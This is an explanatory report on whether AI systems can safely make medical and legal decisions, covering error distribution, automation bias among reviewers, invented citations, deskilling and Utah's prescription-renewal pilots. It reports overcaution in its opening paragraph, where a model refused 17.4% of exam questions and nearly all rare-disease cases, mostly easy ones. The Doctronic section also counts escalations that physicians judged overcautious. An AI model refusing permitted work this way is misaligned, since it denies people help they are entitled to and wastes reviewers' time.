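Other new models refuse to answer, which is safer, but they don't always refuse the right questions. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was right on 96.6% of the licensing exam questions it answered but refused 17.4% of them. It refused 99.4% of a set of rare-disease cases. Most of the refused exam questions were not hard. Of the 258 that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, the three other models tested all answered 215 correctly. The refusals look more like the result of a safety filter than of uncertainty. If a clinic used them to decide which cases to escalate, its doctors would spend much of their time on easy cases while some of the model's mistakes went unreviewed.

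### Equal accuracy, unequal harm

An error rate, even when it is measured perfectly, doesn't show which clients the errors affect. Suppose two advisers each handle 10,000 requests from patients, of which 250 are emergencies, and each adviser is wrong in 200 cases. Adviser A's mistakes are all minor, such as scheduling a review in six months instead of twelve. Adviser B handles every routine request correctly but tells 200 of the patients with emergencies to wait. If one in ten of those delays is fatal, Adviser B's mistakes lead to 20 deaths.

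| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors in 9,750 routine cases** | 200 | 0 |
| **Errors in 250 emergencies** | 0 | 200 |
| **Accuracy** | 98% | 98% |
| **Share of emergencies recognised** | 100% | 20% |
| **Deaths** | 0 | 20 |

A system that never recognised an emergency would still be 97.5% accurate. Small tests are also unlikely to reveal the difference between the advisers, because a random sample of 100 requests would contain two or three emergencies on average, and about 8% of such samples would contain none. To tell them apart, a tester would have to collect emergencies deliberately and report those results separately.

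Some evidence suggests that models resemble Adviser B. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) had experts write five difficult clinical tasks and weight each marking criterion by its importance. The Gemini, GPT and Claude models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. But only ten criteria were trivial, and they may have been easier to meet. No doctors attempted the tasks, so we don't know whether they would have shown the same pattern. The stress tests in which models kept recognising urgent problems are evidence against this resemblance.

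Improving a model's accuracy doesn't by itself solve this problem. If Adviser B's accuracy rose to 99.5%, it would still make 50 errors in 10,000 cases. If all 50 were missed emergencies, one emergency in five would still go unrecognised.

### One mistake, repeated for every client

Doctors make mistakes too, but they don't all make the same ones. Suppose a new drug is dangerous in combination with ramipril, and 1,000 of a million patients take both. If one doctor in twenty doesn't know about the danger, about 50 of those patients will have their ramipril renewed when it shouldn't be. If a single system handles all the renewals and doesn't account for the danger, this will happen to all 1,000. Epic's second sepsis model was running in 731 hospitals by August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, so a flaw in it could affect patients across the country at once.

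The same uniformity can also be an advantage. If the system handles the combination correctly and one doctor in five does not, the system protects about 200 patients whom doctors would have put at risk. Its supplier can also correct a mistake everywhere in a day, whereas retraining thousands of doctors takes years. Professionals are also less independent of one another than the example implies. They read the same guidelines and attend the same schools, so they can share a false theory, as surgeons did about radical mastectomy. Still, one doctor's mistake may look odd to the next doctor or to a pharmacist, whereas a mistake repeated in every renewal does not stand out.

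Having a second AI system check the first helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each erred in 2% of cases and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong in four cases out of 10,000. If they made identical mistakes, both would be wrong in 200.

Real models fall between these extremes, and their mistakes seem to overlap most on hard questions. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different developers gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same text. *From Small to Large* (2026) found 107 medical questions that all twelve of its models got wrong. Some of those questions may be defective, since in the published examples the models agreed and only the answer key differed. In Okonkwo's results on a difficult specialist exam, only 13% of the questions Fable 5 missed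 were ones that the other three models all got right. This also suggests that mistakes overlap, but it doesn't rule out defective questions.

Asking the same model again can be even less useful. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested Gemma 2, a small model, on 200 exam questions, each asked in five different styles. On 77 questions, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. Larger models make fewer mistakes, but none of these studies suggests that their remaining mistakes are more independent. A second model is therefore more useful for catching the first one's occasional slips than for checking its answers in hard cases, where a client most needs a second opinion.

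## Can a professional who reviews the output catch its errors?

The usual response to failures like these is to have a qualified person approve every output before it takes effect. Williams describes a model rule that New York's courts introduced in 2026 and judges there may adopt. It lets lawyers use AI but requires them to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings and make sure they contain no invented cases. Utah's prescription pilots also began with doctors checking the renewals.

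If a system is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who catches nine in ten of its errors and never rejects a correct output would reduce the error rate to 0.2%. The reviewer would have to be very good to do this.

### Why it is hard to supervise a good machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead people to reject it. It can also make people miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

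In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained much of why people struggle to catch an automated system's errors. Engineers automated a process because they thought the human operator was unreliable, then asked that operator to watch the automation and take over when it failed. Bainbridge pointed out that people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators who seldom do the job by hand also lose the skill, yet they have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. And if the computer uses more information than a person can handle, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

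Suppose a doctor approves 100 prescription renewals a day and the system is wrong once in a thousand. On average, an error will reach the doctor every ten working days. If the system becomes ten times more accurate, an error will reach the doctor only every twenty weeks, and a doctor who has stopped reading the requests properly will have almost nothing to alert them to the lapse.

Experiments can't easily reproduce conditions in which the AI rarely makes mistakes, because researchers need enough mistakes to measure how often reviewers catch them. Participants who repeatedly see bad advice may become more suspicious than a real reviewer would, so experiments could overstate how well review works.

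### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model with document retrieval, and the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

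That is a clear benefit overall, but the physicians were much less reliable at catching CORA's errors. In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 65%. The result depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
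|---|---|---|
| **Physician wrong, CORA right: physician corrected the answer** | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| **Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer** | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Developers add citations partly so that users can check the answer. But a passage CORA cited could be about the right disease or drug without showing that its answer was right, and physicians did not reliably notice this. The numbers in the bottom row are small, however. The researchers also did not vary the citations at random, so the questions with convincing but misleading citations may simply have been harder.

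Training in the limits of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those with flawed advice. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for the group with flawed advice.

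If the second group did as well as the first on its three unaltered cases, it was right in about 62% of the altered ones. So the doctors often reached the right diagnosis despite bad advice, but far less often than a safety check should. The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, even when the system gave a visual explanation.

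In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25%, and the most experienced 46%. The radiologists would presumably have got some of these images wrong without any suggestion, because neighbouring ratings can be hard to tell apart, but the size of the gap suggests that the wrong suggestions led many of them into errors they would not otherwise have made.

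### Is the pair better than the machine alone?

A reviewer can also do harm by overruling a system that was right. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. People with AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

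Most of those experiments predate current language models, but later medical trials fit the pattern. *AI Consilium* describes a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In another, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better but took longer, and they did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave either the first opinion or the second. Doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

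In the study by Chanda and colleagues, CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians' final answers were right in 608 (82.6%). Using CORA's answers unchanged would have resulted in 36 fewer errors. When only CORA or the physician was right at first, it was CORA 171 times and the physician 48 times. A physician with no particular reason to object would therefore have done better to accept CORA's answer.

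The physicians may still have been useful as reviewers. The count gives every error equal weight, and a reviewer who stops one fatal mistake may be worth having even if they introduce several trivial ones. The physicians also had only a written question, while a doctor in a clinic can look at the patient and may learn something that wasn't in the system's input. But where a system is clearly more accurate than its reviewer and both have the same information, the evidence suggests that review will often lower accuracy.

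### Kenya: the system checks the clinician

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, instead uses AI to review its clinicians' work. Its clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see the patients and make the decisions. Software called AI Consult reads their notes as they write them and gives a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician can ignore a yellow signal but must open and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

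*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated the notes found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer for every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. Unlike most of the evidence on professional review, these results came from real patients in busy clinics.

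The study also has weaknesses. Staff from Penda and OpenAI carried it out, and the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. The raters judged care from the notes, so if the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, their care could have looked better than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

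Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later reported a randomised trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts again rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the AI group's patients and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance. With so few failures, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, though probably not a large one.

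In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that had triggered red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 42 (about 4%) unsafe to some degree. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of cases, followed part of it in 57.3% and ignored it in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. Since so few outputs were unsafe, in most of those cases clinicians must have failed to act fully on sound advice.

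Reviewers can also trust AI too little, the opposite of automation bias. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* cites experiments in which auditors were averse to advice because it came from AI. Training that only makes professionals more suspicious could lead them to reject more good advice along with the bad.

Some clinicians did benefit from a warning. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. She said AI Consult helped her catch a possible heart defect that she "would have missed on any other day." A specialist confirmed the defect.

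This arrangement avoids several of Bainbridge's ironies. The clinician still examines every patient, so the skill gets regular use, and nobody has to watch a screen for rare mistakes. If the system misses something, the patient is usually no worse off than without it. But every patient still needs a clinician, and the median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool. Penda's results are good evidence for using AI to assist clinicians, but they provide little evidence on whether a doctor could safely supervise a system that made the decisions.

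### Invented citations

An invented court case should be among the easiest AI errors to catch, because a lawyer can look it up in minutes. Legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the database of such incidents that Williams cites. It mostly covers cases where a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). It listed 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025).

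*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the count had reached 2,334 by November 23, 2026. But growth has slowed, with 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and does not think invented citations are a major problem. Courts may also have become less inclined to write about them, which would lower the count even if the filings had not changed.

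Many of these lawyers had not reviewed the output at all. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware dispute in which the opposing side complained that a brief contained invented quotations. The lawyer admitted that he had used an AI tool to revise the brief and had not checked the citations. He filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases. Brinsa notes that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. In June 2026, Masnick reported on another group of lawyers who cited fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing further fake cases.

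These cases show that a duty to review doesn't ensure that anyone reviews. They don't measure how often careful review fails, because the database can't include the fabrications that lawyers removed before filing.

Invented references also get past reviewers in academic publishing, on a larger scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were invented. Preprint moderators and journals' checks caught only a fraction of them. Peer reviewers may know a field well, but they seldom look up every reference.

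Consulting firms also sell work that several people are supposed to have checked. In 2025, Deloitte gave the Australian government a report, worth about A$440,000, on a system for penalising welfare recipients. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid part of the fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a language model (Yuvaraj, 2025, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*). In June 2026, Hale described similar problems on the technology site TechRadar with a report about AI from KPMG, another large firm.

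Williams contrasts invented references, which are visible in the output, with omissions, such as a binding decision that the system failed to mention. A reviewer can find a missing decision only by repeating the research, because nothing in the text indicates that it is missing. The missing blood pressure reading in the ramipril case is a similar omission. A doctor who sees only "renew, same dose" would have to open the record to discover the omission, and by then would have done much of the work of deciding the request.

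### Does checking cost more than the tool saves?

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that as AI makes legal work faster, lawyers have a correspondingly greater duty to check the results by hand, so the net value of using it is often negligible. Lawyers must not mislead a court, and Yuvaraj thinks this means they must verify everything an AI tool produces.

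We can test this with a formula from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026). The expected cost of using the tool is the sum of the costs of running it, checking its output, and redoing the work whenever the check finds an error. Suppose that a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief that cites 30 cases. Producing a draft with an AI tool takes half an hour of the lawyer's time, and one draft in five contains a serious error. The lawyer can check that the cases exist, read them to see whether they support the argument, or repeat the research to look for missing cases. If a check reveals a serious error, the lawyer writes the brief from scratch. These figures are invented but not wildly implausible.

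| Depth of checking | Hours of checking | Faulty drafts caught | Expected total hours | Briefs with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 20% |
| Confirm that the cases exist | 1 | 40% | 2.3 | 12% |
| Also read the cases | 6 | 80% | 8.1 | 4% |
| Also repeat the research | 9 | 95% | 11.4 | 1% |

In the third row, for example, the total is 0.5 + 6 + (0.2 × 0.8 × 10), or 8.1 hours. With the fullest check, using the tool takes longer than writing the brief, as Yuvaraj predicts. But lawyers also make mistakes, and if 4% of this lawyer's own briefs contain a serious error, using the tool and reading the cited cases gives the same error rate and saves almost two hours.

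A more accurate tool saves time only if it lets the lawyer check less. Suppose that only one draft in twenty is faulty. The fullest check still takes about ten hours in total, so it saves no time. But confirming only that the cases exist takes 1.7 hours and now leaves errors in 3% of briefs, a lower rate than the lawyer's own.

So the paradox depends mostly on whether a lawyer may check less when a tool is known to be good. According to Williams, the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on AI appears to allow this when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. But lawyers rarely have such tests for the task in front of them, and without a measured error rate, they can't tell whether the draft came from the tool in the table or the better one.

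Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a practitioner's critique, objects that the argument rests on no new empirical evidence and that lawyers use AI for parts of a file rather than all of it. That objection seems fair. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) also notes that checking takes little effort when the stakes are low. A lawyer can read an AI-written email to a client in a minute. Checking is also easy when software can do it, as when confirming that a case exists. The paradox is most convincing for work where errors have serious consequences and a proper check means doing the job again.

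### Loss of skill

Checking also depends on the reviewer being able to do the job. The best-known evidence that AI can erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations from the three months before the centres introduced it with examinations from the three months after, all done without AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

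If the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas, about six in every hundred patients would have left with one that the same doctors would previously have found. The drop is more worrying because the doctors were experienced specialists.

The study does not rule out other explanations. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients examined after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones. The centres also carried out nearly twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Three months is quite a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. Perhaps the doctors had instead become less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then test both groups without it.

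At Penda, by contrast, clinicians seem to have learned what triggered the tool's red alerts and avoided it in advance. Over the course of the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which clinicians first received a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. But the researchers did not switch the tool off to see whether the improvement lasted, and clinicians could learn to avoid alerts without becoming better clinicians.

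The two studies may have had different results because of what the tools left for people to do. In Nairobi, clinicians had to reach their own view before the software gave feedback on it, whereas in the Polish centres the software marked the spot while the doctor was still looking. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the studies differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

Junior professionals could be affected more, since they have no established skill to fall back on. Bainbridge noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant are often its former manual operators, and warned that later generations won't have their experience. In Dratsch's mammogram study, when the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists were right less than half as often as the most experienced. If firms give the routine work to AI, juniors will lose much of the practice that would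 make them experienced.

There is less direct evidence on whether this is already happening. Herman's *AI in accountancy* previews research by the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, which examined a medium-sized practice and followed four people's use of AI for six months. The risks it lists include weaker training for junior staff, over-reliance and a loss of professional scepticism. The study can show how such problems might arise, but four people are too few to show how common they are.

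### When review worked

Reviewers did best when they had something to check the output against. Physicians almost always rejected CORA's wrong answers when they could see that none of its citations supported them. An opposing lawyer can almost always expose an invented case by searching a legal database. Reviewers did much worse when their only evidence was a plausible passage or a suggested rating.

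Reviewers probably also do better if they form their own view before seeing the output. The physicians who used CORA and the clinicians at Penda did this, and both groups improved overall. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* recommends that accountants record an independent estimate first, but warns that people may then cling to a mistaken one. None of these studies isolated the effect of forming a view first, so the size of the benefit is unknown. However, a reviewer who works out every case independently saves little time.

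The design of the warnings mattered a great deal at Penda. Clinicians had to request advice from the first version of AI Consult, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Its developers then made it run automatically, but early tests produced so many red alerts that they had to raise the threshold for triggering one. They also found that a warning helped little once the clinician had explained the plan to the patient, because changing the plan was then awkward. Even after these changes, the tool's effect grew only when managers actively encouraged staff to use it.

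Finally, the reviewer needs knowledge or information that the system lacks. A doctor who knows that a patient has been skipping tablets can correct a system that receives only the request. But a doctor is unlikely to catch many of its errors if they have only the same request, are less accurate than the system, and have a hundred more requests to approve that day.

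## Where do systems already decide alone, and on what evidence?

Since 2018, American clinics have been able to screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor looking at the photographs of their eyes. In a large Swedish trial, software decided which mammograms needed a second reader. Utah has approved the broadest handover so far, letting software renew prescriptions, though doctors still checked every renewal for at least the first seven months.

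### Diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it threatens sight, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks, but many don't get them. IDx-DR, from an Iowa company now called Digital Diagnostics, lets a primary care clinic do the check during an ordinary visit. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist, or that they don't and should come back in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

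The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 based on a trial at ten primary care sites. Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, ran the trial with colleagues and enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. Clinic staff with no experience of photographing eyes took the images after four hours of training. Professional photographers also took more detailed images of the same patients, which an independent centre in Wisconsin graded to provide the reference standard. The researchers set targets in advance of more than 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, and more than 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears.

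| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| **Software: see a specialist** | 173 | 65 |
| **Software: come back in a year** | 25 | 556 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The software produced a result for 96% of the people whose images the Wisconsin centre could grade. With only 198 cases of disease, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 82% to 92%, so the software may fall slightly short of its target.

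The trial did not test eye doctors on the same patients. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly detected between about a third and three-quarters of cases. The software looks good against those figures, but comparisons between separate studies are rough.

IDx-DR's narrow remit makes its errors easier to tolerate. It is for adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no symptoms such as blurred vision, and clinics must use a particular camera. The software therefore answers the same predefined question for every patient. A false alarm sends the patient to a specialist unnecessarily. A missed case is more serious, but the disease usually progresses slowly and the patient should be back within a year. However, the software doesn't look for glaucoma, which an eye doctor might notice during the same examination.

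This kind of screening also reached more people in a randomised trial. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to AI screening at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the AI group completed the eye check within six months, compared with 22% of the referred group. So for most of the referred patients, the realistic alternative to AI screening was no examination. The trial was too small and too short to show whether AI screening helped preserve sight.

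### Mammograms in Sweden

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram because each misses some cancers the other finds. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could decide when one radiologist was enough. Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the areas the software had marked as suspicious, and they decided which women to recall for further tests.

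| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
| **Cancers found between screenings** | 82 | 93 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Specificity** | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, because some of them would never have caused harm. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues therefore focused on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Many of these are cancers that the radiologists missed or that grew quickly. If dropping the second reader was a mistake, interval cancers should have become more common.

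The rate of interval cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18. The study narrowly ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do. It did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers, since a small increase would also fit the data.

MASAI is nevertheless the strongest evidence in this section because it measured the results of the whole arrangement. In Dratsch's experiment, wrong suggestions led radiologists to misread mammograms. The same may well have happened in Sweden, but any cancers missed for that reason would mostly have turned up among the 82 interval cancers.

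A radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial and decided on every recall, so it doesn't show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk ones. The trial also tested only one AI product in one region. In countries such as the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular rules for a company during a trial period. In October 2025, the New York start-up Doctronic signed an agreement with the office to renew prescriptions by chatbot. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) described these prescriptions as the first in the country to come from a bot rather than a doctor. The state agreed not to enforce some licensing rules against the company, but injured patients can still sue.

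The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. The patient proves who they are and photographs the label of their current medicine. The software compares the label with a national database of prescriptions, and if it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose, it refers the case to a doctor. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the medicine is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests the patient should have had. If nothing seems wrong, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

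The list has about 190 drugs, including ramipril. It leaves out controlled drugs and injections but includes blood thinners, antidepressants and medicines for heart failure.

Doctronic's own physicians are supposed to withdraw in stages. Under the agreement, they review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients after it does. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. However, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the first 250 applies to each class of medication, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies both numbers to each group of medicines. The list has at least nine classes, so counting by class would raise the number of renewals checked in advance from 250 to at least 2,250. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill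 pilot program in Utah* says the company checks only 10% of cases in the second stage.

Two other companies have similar agreements. Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines such as SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. Its system must escalate patients who are pregnant or show signs of suicidal thoughts or mania. Nolla Health's app makes a diagnosis and issues a new prescription, rather than renewing an existing one. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), the patient scans their face and fills in a medical history, and the software scores their acne and chooses from eight treatments.

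| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew psychiatric drugs | Diagnose and treat acne |
| **Doctor checks before release** | First 250 | First 250 | First 100 |
| **Doctor checks afterwards** | Next 1,000 | Next 1,000 | Next 400 |
| **Monthly check after that** | 5–10% | Random sample | At least 10% |

Legion also has to meet numerical targets. According to a briefing from the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with its system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's system can also renew SSRIs such as sertraline, but the company's agreement sets no pass mark for any of the rates it must measure, including agreement with physicians.

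Nolla checks fewer cases, which is easier to defend. Its chief executive says the eight treatments, all applied to the skin, can cause only local irritation or dryness. The larger risk is probably that the patient has something other than acne.

Utah is likely to approve more of these schemes. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reported three new ones in October that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. In slides for the state's medical board (State of Utah, *Healthcare AI*), officials asked for help evaluating about 40 more proposals.

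### Did doctors agree with Doctronic 91% or 97% of the time?

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent care consultations held by video or phone, co-written by both of the company's founders. The system's treatment plan was consistent with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, and its first diagnosis matched in 81%. The patients had new complaints, so the study provides little evidence on whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months.

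In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. Doctronic's system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Both figures people have quoted for how often doctors agreed with the recommended renewals, 91% and 97%, come from the state's data sheet.

The first physician to review a renewal the system recommended agreed with it 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, that physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. In about two-thirds of those cases, the second physician thought the extra information was unnecessary and accepted the renewal. At least one physician therefore accepted the renewal in 97% of all cases.

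Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) cited the 97% and called the results "very reasonable". But the second physician's opinion could not lower the approval rate, because it could overturn the first physician's objection to a renewal but not an approval. If both physicians had needed to approve each renewal, the rate would have been at most 91%, and lower if the second had objected to any that the first accepted.

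The lower figure, 91%, is the better estimate of how often an ordinary reviewer would have approved the renewal. The higher figure is also reasonable, because doctors differ in how cautious they are, and one doctor's request for another test doesn't make the renewal wrong. MYCIN's evaluators disagreed with one another far more often. Both figures fall short of Legion's 98% target.

The physicians on both sides of these disputes worked for Doctronic. They were also reviewing a recommendation the system had already made, using information it had collected, so they were more likely to agree with it than if they had taken the history themselves.

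### How much of the agreement is chance?

The state also reports that physicians thought escalation was appropriate in 69% of their reviews of escalated cases and overcautious in 31%. If "overcautious" means the physician would have renewed the prescription, and each review counts as one case, the results for 1,000 requests, using the first physician's opinion, would be as follows.

| | Physician would renew | Physician wants more first | Total |
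|---|---|---|---|
| **System renews** | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| **System escalates** | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| **Total** | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The system and the physician agree in 848 of the 1,000 cases (655 + 193), or about 85%. Physicians would have renewed 742 of the prescriptions, so a program that renewed every one would already agree with them 74% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a standard way to correct for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect if the two sides made their decisions independently, at the same overall rates. Here, both would renew in 0.72 × 0.742 = 53.4% of cases and both would hold back in 0.28 × 0.258 = 7.2%, so chance alone would produce agreement in 60.6%. Kappa is the observed gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

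κ = (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the program that renews everything would score 0. Doctronic's system is clearly distinguishing between cases, but its decisions differ noticeably from a physician's. Using the 97% figure instead raises overall agreement to 89% and kappa to about 0.71.

Kappa weights both kinds of disagreement equally, though their consequences differ greatly. The 87 overcautious escalations waste doctors' time and delay some patients, while the 65 renewals could hurt someone once no doctor checks them in advance. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. The system would then presumably approve some of the 87, but probably also some of the 193 requests that physicians thought it was right to hold back, and the published figures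 would describe a more cautious system than the one in use.

The state's slides give a more favourable comparison, in which reviewers agree with the system as often as with each other. This would be good evidence if pairs of doctors had reviewed a random sample of requests. It would be much weaker if second doctors mostly saw disputed cases, because doctors would disagree more often on those.

### The results up to September

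The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later figures from data that Doctronic reported to the state, and the public radio station KUER published them on 22 October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary of the investigation, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter.

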